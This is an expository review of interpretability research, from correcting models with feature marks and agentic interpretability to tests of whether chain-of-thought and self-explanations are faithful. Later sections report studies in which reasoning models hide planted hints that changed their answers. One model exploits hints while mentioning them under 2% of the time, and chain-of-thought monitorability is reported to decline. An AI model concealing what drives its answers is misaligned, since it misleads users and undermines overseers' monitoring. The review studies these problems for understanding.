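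In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants saw attributions from an image model that relied on the background instead of the animal. They knew the model should rely on the animal, and the attributions showed that it didn't. Even so, they rejected it less clearly than models with other faults, and some still recommended it.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, studied the corrections in two experiments with 713 people. Nourani and colleagues had found that people who saw an AI's correct answers first relied on it too much and made more mistakes, so Pesenti and colleagues varied when the AI's errors appeared. Participants saw blurred photos with a box that supposedly showed where an AI had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Their corrections were generally satisfactory, and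 the order of the errors had only small, inconsistent effects on correction quality.

That is reassuring about order, but the task relied on recognising faces, which almost everyone can do. Schramowski and colleagues point out that even experts don't always know the right reason for a prediction, and nobody can say for certain what an early infection should look like on a leaf. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to the copies made from unreliable corrections. Ross and colleagues penalise the model for using the marked features instead of deleting them, partly because the marks may be imprecise.

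A system could also question the person. *Talking Back* (2025) describes a program called Frank that challenges its user when a new label seems to conflict with an earlier one for a similar example. The paper proposes letting the user reply with a reason, for instance that one property is much larger in the new example. This exchange would catch some slips, though not mistakes the user makes consistently, and would give the program a contrastive explanation to learn from.

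Marking features also takes time, though marking a small share of the examples is sometimes enough. On one set of artificial images, Ross and colleagues switched a network from one rule to another by annotating about 5% of the examples, or only 50 examples if every round of training included them. When nobody knows which features a model should rely on, they suggest training a series of models, each penalised for relying on the features that earlier ones used most. An expert then picks the model that relies on the most sensible features, without marking anything. On the digits with grey squares, the second model in the series was already as accurate as one trained without squares.

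### Showing the approved reason

The penalty acts on an explanation, so training might satisfy it by changing the explanation while the model keeps using the old features. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found this in a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They penalised the network when its top-layer attention didn't match the words people had highlighted as reasons, then checked it with attribution methods that hadn't been used in training.

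The table shows agreement with the human highlights, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The methods ALTI and DecompX trace influence through all the layers. The last two columns show classification scores (F1, here out of 100) on reviews from the same source as the training data and on reviews from Amazon.

| Training | Method used in the penalty | ALTI | DecompX | Same source | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
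| No penalty | 35.6 (top layer), 27.9 (all layers) | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 83.9 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 84.1 |
| Strict limit on attention across all layers | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 81.4 |

With the penalty on the top layer, attention there came to match the human reasons, but the other methods showed little or no change. The network could still use the other words in lower layers, where the penalty didn't apply. Its scores on other sets of reviews still rose slightly on average, so better performance on new data doesn't prove that a model has adopted the approved reasons.

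When Ferreira and colleagues instead forced attention across all the layers to match people's highlights, every method showed a change, and classification got worse. The words that people highlight may leave out information that a classifier needs. Matching a model's attention to a person's highlights can therefore make its reasons more like hers but its answers less accurate, even when the highlights are sensible.

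The plant network needs the same scrutiny. Schramowski and colleagues penalised a late layer, where each position combines information from a wide area of the image, so a position over the leaf could still carry information about the agar. They also chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the resulting attribution maps, so the maps can't serve as independent evidence. The tests with a replaced background do provide independent evidence. If the retrained network had ignored the background, replacing it should have made no difference, but balanced accuracy fell from 95% to 87% or 82%. The original network's fell much further, from 99% to 81% or 50%. Retraining had greatly reduced the network's dependence on the agar but probably hadn't eliminated it.

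## Language models that teach people about themselves

Retraining left the plant network partly dependent on the agar, which the researchers could discover only by changing the photos. A person can also ask a language model questions, and the model can try to work out what she has misunderstood. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes building explanation methods on this ability. Its definition of agentic interpretability has three parts.

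- **Proactive help.** The model does more than answer questions. It may clear up a point nobody asked about, suggest what to look at next or change its approach. This could help people like the credit card applicants in *Explanation Navigator*, who misread charts without realising that they had anything to ask.
- **Several turns.** The person's understanding grows over a conversation, in which either side can return to a point and refine it.
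- **Mutual mental models.** The model keeps track of what the person knows and where she is confused, and uses this to decide what to explain. She in turn develops a better mental model of it.

The model's picture of the person can be implicit, as when it takes into account that she said earlier she knows nothing about gravitational waves, or it can be an explicit, organised record of what she has and hasn't understood. Kim and colleagues argue that a model with no information about its user would have to guess what she needs, and would succeed only by luck or by explaining at great length. That is a good argument for giving the model some information about the user, but a few lines about her background might be enough.

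In one of Kim and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a language model plays chess better than any person. It identifies that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, so it sets her puzzles slightly too hard to solve alone and talks her through them. They also value the player's understanding for its own sake, because they worry that people will otherwise fall behind increasingly capable models.

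### What inspection does better

Kim and colleagues do not want to replace inspective interpretability, which needs no cooperation from the model, and they concede several advantages to it.

| | Inspective | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Can aim for an exhaustive and precise account of a mechanism | Covers what comes up in the conversation, and may miss important behaviour |
| Cost of developing a method | Researchers can make a proven method faster without involving people | A full test needs people, who differ in background and in what they ask |
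| What remains afterwards | A chart, a list of rules or a description of a mechanism that others can check | A conversation, and a summary if the user asks for one |
| What it needs from the model | Access to its inputs and outputs, or to its internals | Cooperation, and some ability to explain itself |

Kim and colleagues imagine an "open-model surgery" in which researchers switch off or amplify parts of a model while talking to it, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. The model would describe what had changed, and the researchers could compare its description with their measurements.

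### Two goals and two tests

A person might talk to a model about itself to improve it or to learn from it. Kim and colleagues describe both goals with a concept function *f*, which takes an input *x* and an output *y* and returns the value of some property, *c* = *f(x, y)*. The property might be whether an answer is correct or whether the model would rate it as good.

In the "improve" case, people define the property, and the goal is a changed model *M′* that does better on it than the original model *M*:

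$$\text{average of } f(x, M'(x)) \;>\; \text{average of } f(x, M(x))$$

For example, a coding model might tell a developer that it understands her code base poorly and that she should add the documentation to its standing instructions. If the model solves more of her tasks after she does this, the advice was useful. This test must also limit how much else changes, or she could pass it by switching to a better model.

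Kim and colleagues themselves raise the objection that this test only measures model improvement, and that other methods might achieve more. They reply that a model's proactive help can be added to any of those methods. That may be so, but the test still can't show whether the conversation caused the improvement. To show that, the developer would have to get better results than someone with the same tools and time but no advice from the model.

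In the "learn" case, the person has to predict the property *c*, which belongs to the model. She sees new inputs, and perhaps outputs, and gives a guess *ĉ* for each. Her score is the share of cases in which *ĉ* equals *c*, so this tests simulatability.

Suppose a language model grades answers as good or bad, and a person predicts its grades for 20 answers. The model then tells her in conversation that it favors flowery language, and she predicts its grades for 20 new answers of the same kinds.

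| Answers in each quiz | Model's grade | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 long and flowery | Good | 5 | 8 |
| 4 short and flowery | Bad | 2 | 0 |
| 4 long and plain | Bad | 2 | 4 |
| 4 short and plain | Bad | 2 | 4 |
| **All 20** | | **11 (55%)** | **16 (80%)** |

She has learned something, although answering "bad" every time would have scored 60%. But she now wrongly expects the model to rate short flowery answers as good, because the model's description of itself left out length. The quiz can detect this mistake because its correct answers come from running the model, not from the model's description of itself. Without the short flowery answers, she would have had a perfect score and nobody would have noticed the mistake.

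The quiz also needs a comparison group that reads the same information in a fixed note. If that group also reached 80%, the conversation would have added nothing. When nobody can look up the true value of a concept, Kim and colleagues instead use results in the task itself, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

### Lessons from a chess program

The closest evidence comes from two studies that Kim co-authored. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the teacher was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person.

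AlphaZero can't describe the concepts it uses, so Schut and colleagues extracted them from its activations. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it looks ahead along many continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it rated worse, and searched for a simple pattern of activations that was stronger throughout the chosen one. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.

The researchers then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remaining ones because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

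Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
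|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The paper prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the percentage it reports matches 7 of 16.) Together they went from 25% to 46%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour helped because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and come out better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four afterwards.

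A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure how well the players could predict the program. Since AlphaZero is the stronger player, the scores are also some evidence that the players got better at chess. But the study had no comparison group, and the players may only have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway, and they call the study a proof of concept. In their tests, the pupil program learned much less from random AlphaZero positions than from ones chosen to illustrate a concept, but nobody has run that comparison with grandmasters.

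### New words for a machine's concepts

People learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples because nobody had words for them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposed inventing words for such concepts, and *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google.

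A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and collected questions that ended with a request for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. They paired each question with one answer that had the intended property, such as flattery, and one that didn't. Training changed nothing in Gemma except the new word's embedding.

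The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant. Its training had included no definitions, so it might have invented the reply. To check, they replaced the word in the prompt with the description and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training answers each version closed. A figure above 100% means Gemma went further than the training answers.

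| Intended property | New word | Gemma's description of it | Best one-word synonym from Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the descriptions worked on Gemma, but they may not work on people. Gemma described its word for wrong answers as meaning incoherent replies with cut-off sentences and missing words. Someone who read that would expect broken text and might not watch for wrong answers that are fluent.

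Gemma's synonyms for an early version of the word for one-sentence answers included an odd one, "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes both models answer more briefly but doesn't mean "brief" to people.

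Neither study involved the kind of conversation Kim and colleagues propose. The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero anything, and it did not track what each of them found difficult. Gemma could read the new words but not write them, and most of them stood for properties people had chosen, so the person was mainly teaching the machine. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial in which a language model tracks what a person understands about it, teaches them over several turns, and then has them predict its behaviour. Prasai and colleagues built a chat assistant for examining a model's internals, but it only responds to what people ask.

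### Can a person trust such a teacher?

The proposal depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that agentic interpretability may be unsuitable if a model successfully deceives people, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses such as auditing a model for hidden goals. In 2025 they thought that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up. They add that a deceptive model would have difficulty staying consistent through a long conversation, especially if researchers were altering its internals during it.

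The last point is plausible but untested. A long conversation also gives the model more information about the person. To teach her well, the model needs information about what she believes and which explanations convince her, and it would need the same information to mislead her. Kim and colleagues mention that a model's picture of its user can affect the model's behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways.

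A cooperative model may still not know why it behaves as it does. It may handle long texts badly, for instance, without being able to warn anyone. Kim and colleagues compare such a model to native speakers, who produce correct sentences but struggle to explain the grammar. The researchers propose that the person and the model investigate together. The person suggests a hypothetical input, the model shows what it would do, and both revise their ideas. This method is sensible because the evidence comes from the model's behaviour, and it would have exposed the omission about length in the quiz. However, it also means the person is running experiments on the model, with the model's help. Experiments on self-knowledge address the separate question of how much the model can add from knowledge of itself.

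What people learn also depends on how the conversation goes. Two people who ask different questions may come away with different pictures of the same model, with no shared chart to check them against. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model for a written summary at the end, which people could check and improve. That would give them something to compare, but the same model writes the summary, so the summary could repeat the model's mistakes from the conversation.

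Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) extend this objection in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*. They argue that because the user's questions become part of the method, researchers will find it hard to reproduce a result, compare methods fairly or identify what caused an effect. They also warn that a model's fluent reasons may not reflect the computation behind its output, and that it may invent facts about itself, particularly when someone asks about its limitations.

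The difficulty with reproducing results seems manageable. Lessons with a human tutor also vary, yet researchers can randomly assign many pupils to tutoring or a textbook and compare average scores. The variation makes studies expensive, but not impossible. The warning about invented reasons is more serious for someone outside a study, who has no quiz to show that her new understanding is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also cite research in which laypeople's trust depended on how accurately explanations represented the model, while experts trusted explanations that matched what they already knew. A model that adapts to an expert could therefore please her by confirming her views.

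Their main concern is systems made of several agents, where a conversation with one language model may not reveal the cause of a failure. In their example, a system misperceives something at one step, which restricts its reasoning two steps later and its choice of tool two steps after that, and the failure appears only at the seventh step. The model that chose the tool could explain its choice honestly without having any information about the original error.

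### Language models in place of human subjects

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest having a second language model play the person while researchers develop a method. They still want the method eventually tested with real people on real tasks. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) tests how well AI agents can interpret models. It suggests that simulated users could also stand in for people once they become more accurate, but says it is unclear how well its current tests reflect human understanding.

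Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested such stand-ins, using 14 models, on adapted versions of five published studies with people. They examined whether the stand-ins would rank different kinds of explanation by usefulness in the same order as people had.

A stand-in can get the order right even if its scores are wrong, just as two badly calibrated thermometers can agree on which of two rooms is warmer. If people's average scores with explanations *i* and *j* are *μ<sub>i</sub>* and *μ<sub>j</sub>*, and the stand-in's averages are off by *ε<sub>i</sub>* and *ε<sub>j</sub>*, the order is safe whenever

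$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|.$$

In the teaching study, people learned to judge whether someone was over the alcohol limit. They scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. If a stand-in for these people scored 20 points too high after both kinds of explanation, its score would still be higher after the counterfactual ones. If its score after causal explanations were 23 points too high instead, the order would reverse.

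The next table shows the average rank correlation across the 14 models, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation and −1 reversed rankings.

| Study | What it compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Six ways of presenting a recommendation | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Counterfactual, causal and no explanations | 0.71 |
| Relying on an AI's advice | No advice, advice with highlighted features, advice with similar examples | 0.67 |
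| Improving a classifier | Three dashboards for editing its training data | 0.57 |
| Acting on advice after a loan refusal | Plans that demand smaller or larger changes | 0.51 |

The loan figure is slightly different because it measures how consistently the stand-ins preferred plans that required smaller changes. The results of the three studies with only three conditions also need some caution, because a random ranking of three items would score 0.5 or more half the time. Still, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly in the teaching study, compared with about two expected by chance.

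The study on improving a classifier was the most like a conversation, because the stand-ins had five attempts and saw the results of earlier ones. Its results were also among the least certain. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both scored −0.5, although they had matched the human order perfectly on teaching and reliance. Kenny and colleagues found that models had trouble interpreting the information and using feedback from one attempt to the next. A simulated pupil would have to do both throughout a lesson.

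A simulated pupil also has to be ignorant of the subject. The formula behind the alcohol study is so widely documented that Kenny and colleagues replaced it with invented rules and unnamed features. In a second test of reliance, which used texts, the simulated pupils did so well unaided that explanations could do little to help, and the researchers left the test out of their main results. Running one model many times also doesn't reproduce the differences between people that agentic interpretability is supposed to adapt to.

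Kenny and colleagues recommend using stand-ins to shortlist explanations before testing them on people. For lessons about a model's own concepts, even the shortlist could be misleading. Gemini responded to "lack" much as Gemma did, so a panel of language models might well have shortlisted it as a clear word for brevity.

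## Whether a model's explanation matches its computation

A language model produces a self-explanation as it does any other text, by predicting one likely word after another. Its training data contains many examples of people explaining themselves, so it can write a plausible reason for an answer whether or not that reason contributed to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, while other parts did the arithmetic. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

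If someone asks a model for a reason after it has answered, the model reads the conversation, including its own answer, and can write a reason that fits. A chain of thought, written before the answer, can influence it but may not include everything that produced it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes make a mistake in a written step and then continue as if they hadn't. For instance, a model might give a triangle's longest side as 16, then use the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter. Following the written steps would give a different result.

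Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Changing a step should be able to change the conclusion; the conclusion should really depend on the steps; the explanation should include every critical cause, though it needn't describe every internal calculation; and the reasoning should be sound. Requiring sound reasoning is odd, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly necessary.

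Many researchers assume that a model's chain of thought shows its actual reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 217 based a method or a safety claim on this assumption. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

### Planting a hint

One way to test a model's explanation is to add something to the prompt that is likely to change its answer, then see whether the explanation mentions it. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. The score is the percentage of switched answers for which it does.

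Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's examples, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it led to a wrong answer. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

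Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time (reported in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. In another experiment, reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

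Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with similar hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall. Young also ran a cruder check, searching the reasoning and the final answer separately for words such as "professor". The table shows five of the models.

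| Model | Reasoning openly relies on the hint | Keyword in the reasoning | Keyword in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The last column matters most for an exchange, because a person may see only the final answer. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer, but a model could also have left the hint out to be brief, because the instructions asked for one option. Either way, someone who read only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would not have learned about the hints.

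DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the model may have been updated between the two studies. The choice of judge also affects the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but first under a second procedure that searched for keywords and then had three other language models judge the unclear cases. A model's faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

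The kind of hint also made a large difference. When a hint worked, the reasoning openly relied on it in 79.4% of cases if it was a supposed leaked answer key, but in only 35.5% if it was a claim about the model's earlier answer. Larger models were not consistently more faithful than smaller ones. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

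Unfaithful reasoning can still help someone monitor a model if it tends to reveal the behaviour they are looking for. This property is called monitorability. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had decreased, so results for older models may not apply to newer ones.

### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A network does many things in parallel, and any written account of them must leave something out. When they ran the hint test on three small models, it classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same explanations, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have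 contributed to it, even though it hadn't mentioned the hint. More than 20% of the explanations passed this test in many settings, and up to 60% did in one.

They also found that a hint could influence the answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned it. For example, the professor's remark might lead a model to look for evidence in favour of C, and then to choose C because of that evidence. The written reasoning would accurately describe how the evidence led to C but omit that the remark prompted the model to look for it.

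Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models mention the hint if they get more chances. They generated many explanations for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* explanations would mention it. For the professor hint and a small Google model, the probability was close to 90% with 16 explanations. However, a person in a conversation usually reads only one explanation, and a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each would be enough to give about an 89% chance that at least one of 16 mentions it (1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.89). With hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

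Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But the test counts only cases where the hint changed the answer. A person who isn't told about the hint will be wrong about what the model does without it, so the explanation isn't transparent even if every sentence in it is true.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

A second kind of test measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to altered versions of a question. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question, and guesses how the model will answer the altered one. She then guesses again after seeing the explanation, and the researcher compares both guesses with the model's actual answer.

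Suppose a language model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and has three years of credit history. It explains that her credit history is too short.

| Change to the application | Model's answer | Guess without the explanation | Guess with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £60,000 | Refuse | Lend | Refuse |
| Credit history rises to six years | Lend | Refuse | Lend |
| Income falls to £25,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
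| Applicant moves to a richer area | Lend | Refuse | Refuse |

The explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 25% to 75%. The predictor still gets the last row wrong because the model also uses the applicant's address, which the explanation leaves out. Unlike the hint test, this test counts what the explanation gets right. But like the quiz about flowery answers, it doesn't detect an omission if none of the altered questions involves the omitted factor.

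A rise of 50 points is possible only if the predictor starts low, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

In the loan example, this is 0.50 / 0.75, or about 67%. A score of 100% means the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative score means it misled the predictor.

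Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair usually described real cases that differed in at most two features, and five other language models made the predictions. Explanations from every model made the predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when the predicting models were given chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

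Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its first explanation would have led a reader to expect it to continue.

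### Whether people benefit

Language models may use an explanation differently from people. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B for yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Some explanations were chains of thought and others came after the answer. They then altered the questions to make seven sets of follow-up questions. Three language models wrote one set each, and the other four sets changed a word, a quantifier, an assumption or the context. Changing the quantifier, for example, turns "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"

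In the human study, 28 volunteers predicted a "robot's" answers to the follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4 wrote the explanations.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Mean confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy was about 15 more correct predictions in 700, or a normalised gain of roughly 5%. The change ranged from a six-point gain when the follow-up added context to a two-point loss on questions GPT-3.5 had written. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as modest, and with so few people it could be partly due to chance. The explanation always came in the second phase, so extra time to think may also have contributed. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, which is worrying.

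The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule they could apply to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme of free school lunches for eligible pupils, which helped a volunteer work out what the robot would say about how many pupils were guaranteed lunch. The volunteers remained unsure when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct first guess.

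Language models making the same kind of prediction gained far more, about 15 points for the stronger model and 31 for the weaker one. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the models could apparently decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. The larger gains that Mayne and colleagues report therefore show that the explanations contain useful information, but not how much of it a person would use.

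### Asking about the model's internals

Both of these tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Lindsey and colleagues' study of addition also compared the model's account with what happened inside it, but tracing a network by hand is slow. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, automated the comparison and used the results to train models to give better accounts. They asked the models three types of question and used an inspective method to find the correct answer to each.

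**What does this internal feature represent?** A feature is a pattern in a model's activations. If a feature is strongly active on the words "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". A program runs the model on many texts and records where the feature is active. A second language model then uses each candidate description to predict where the feature will be active, and the program takes the description that gives the most accurate predictions as the correct answer.

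**What would happen if this activation changed?** The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The correct answer is the model's resulting output, which might still be "France" or change to "Italy".

Researchers ask the model how its answer would change without a particular part of the input. For example, they give it a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: B", then run it again without the hint. The second run shows whether the model's choice changes, and to what, which is the correct answer to the researchers' question.

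For the first two types, the researchers insert the feature or activation into the explaining model where a word would normally go. They then train this model to give the correct answer and test it on new cases. They also train a different model on the same questions and answers to find out whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself.

| What the explainer had to describe | The model itself, trained | Another model, trained | The model itself, untrained |
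|---|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Changed activations in Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Removed hints, for Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The first row shows how closely a language model rated the descriptions as matching the reference descriptions, out of 100. The second and third rows show the percentage of answers that were completely right. The other model is Qwen3-8B in the first row and Llama-3.1-8B in the second and third.

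Training made a large difference. Beforehand, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had arranged for the answer to change in about half of them. The self-explainers also learned quickly. With only 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on features and activations.

The models explained themselves better than the other models in the table did, but a related model could do as well. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, scored 77.0 on Llama-3.1-8B's features, as good as Llama-3.1-8B's own score. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a converter to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format. At least for features, the advantage seems to come from having similar internals. An explainer reading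 activations in an unfamiliar format is at a disadvantage that has little to do with self-knowledge.

The hint questions avoid this problem because they contain only text, and the model's advantage was largest on them. But the model only had to predict its own behaviour (what it would answer without the hint), not identify the internal process that had led to the answer.

The reference descriptions of features used as an answer key contain errors, and by one measure the trained model's descriptions predicted activity slightly better. The results of changing activations and removing hints are more reliable answer keys because they come directly from running the model.

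### When the model changes

The explainers that Li and colleagues trained described the model as it was before training. But training can change how a model answers ordinary questions, so an explanation that was right for the original model may be wrong for the trained model giving it. The same problem arises whenever a developer updates a chatbot. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's explanations stay accurate as the model changes.

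They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions of the form "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" The correct answers came from the original model and stayed fixed. A second part of the training objective discouraged changes in the model's ordinary answers:

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\bigr]}_{\text{learn the explanations}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]}_{\text{keep behaving like the original}}$$

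Here *M*<sub>0</sub> is the original model and *M* is the model being trained. The first term is large if *M* gives the fixed explanation *e* a low probability in response to the question *q*. The second term measures how far *M*'s probabilities for an ordinary answer *y* to an input *x* have moved from those of *M*<sub>0</sub>, and *λ* sets that term's weight.

The second term reduced the changes in behaviour but didn't prevent all of them. For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The fixed explanation, that removing the hint would change the answer to B, would then be wrong for the trained model, because its answer wouldn't change.

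When the trained model's old and new behaviour differed in this way, its explanation could match either one. On the hint questions, the explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of these conflicts, although the model had never been trained on an explanation based on that behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgments about stories from Reddit and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the second term, behaviour changed much more, and the explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

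To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the trained one. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, whereas the trained model was right about itself roughly 88% of the time.

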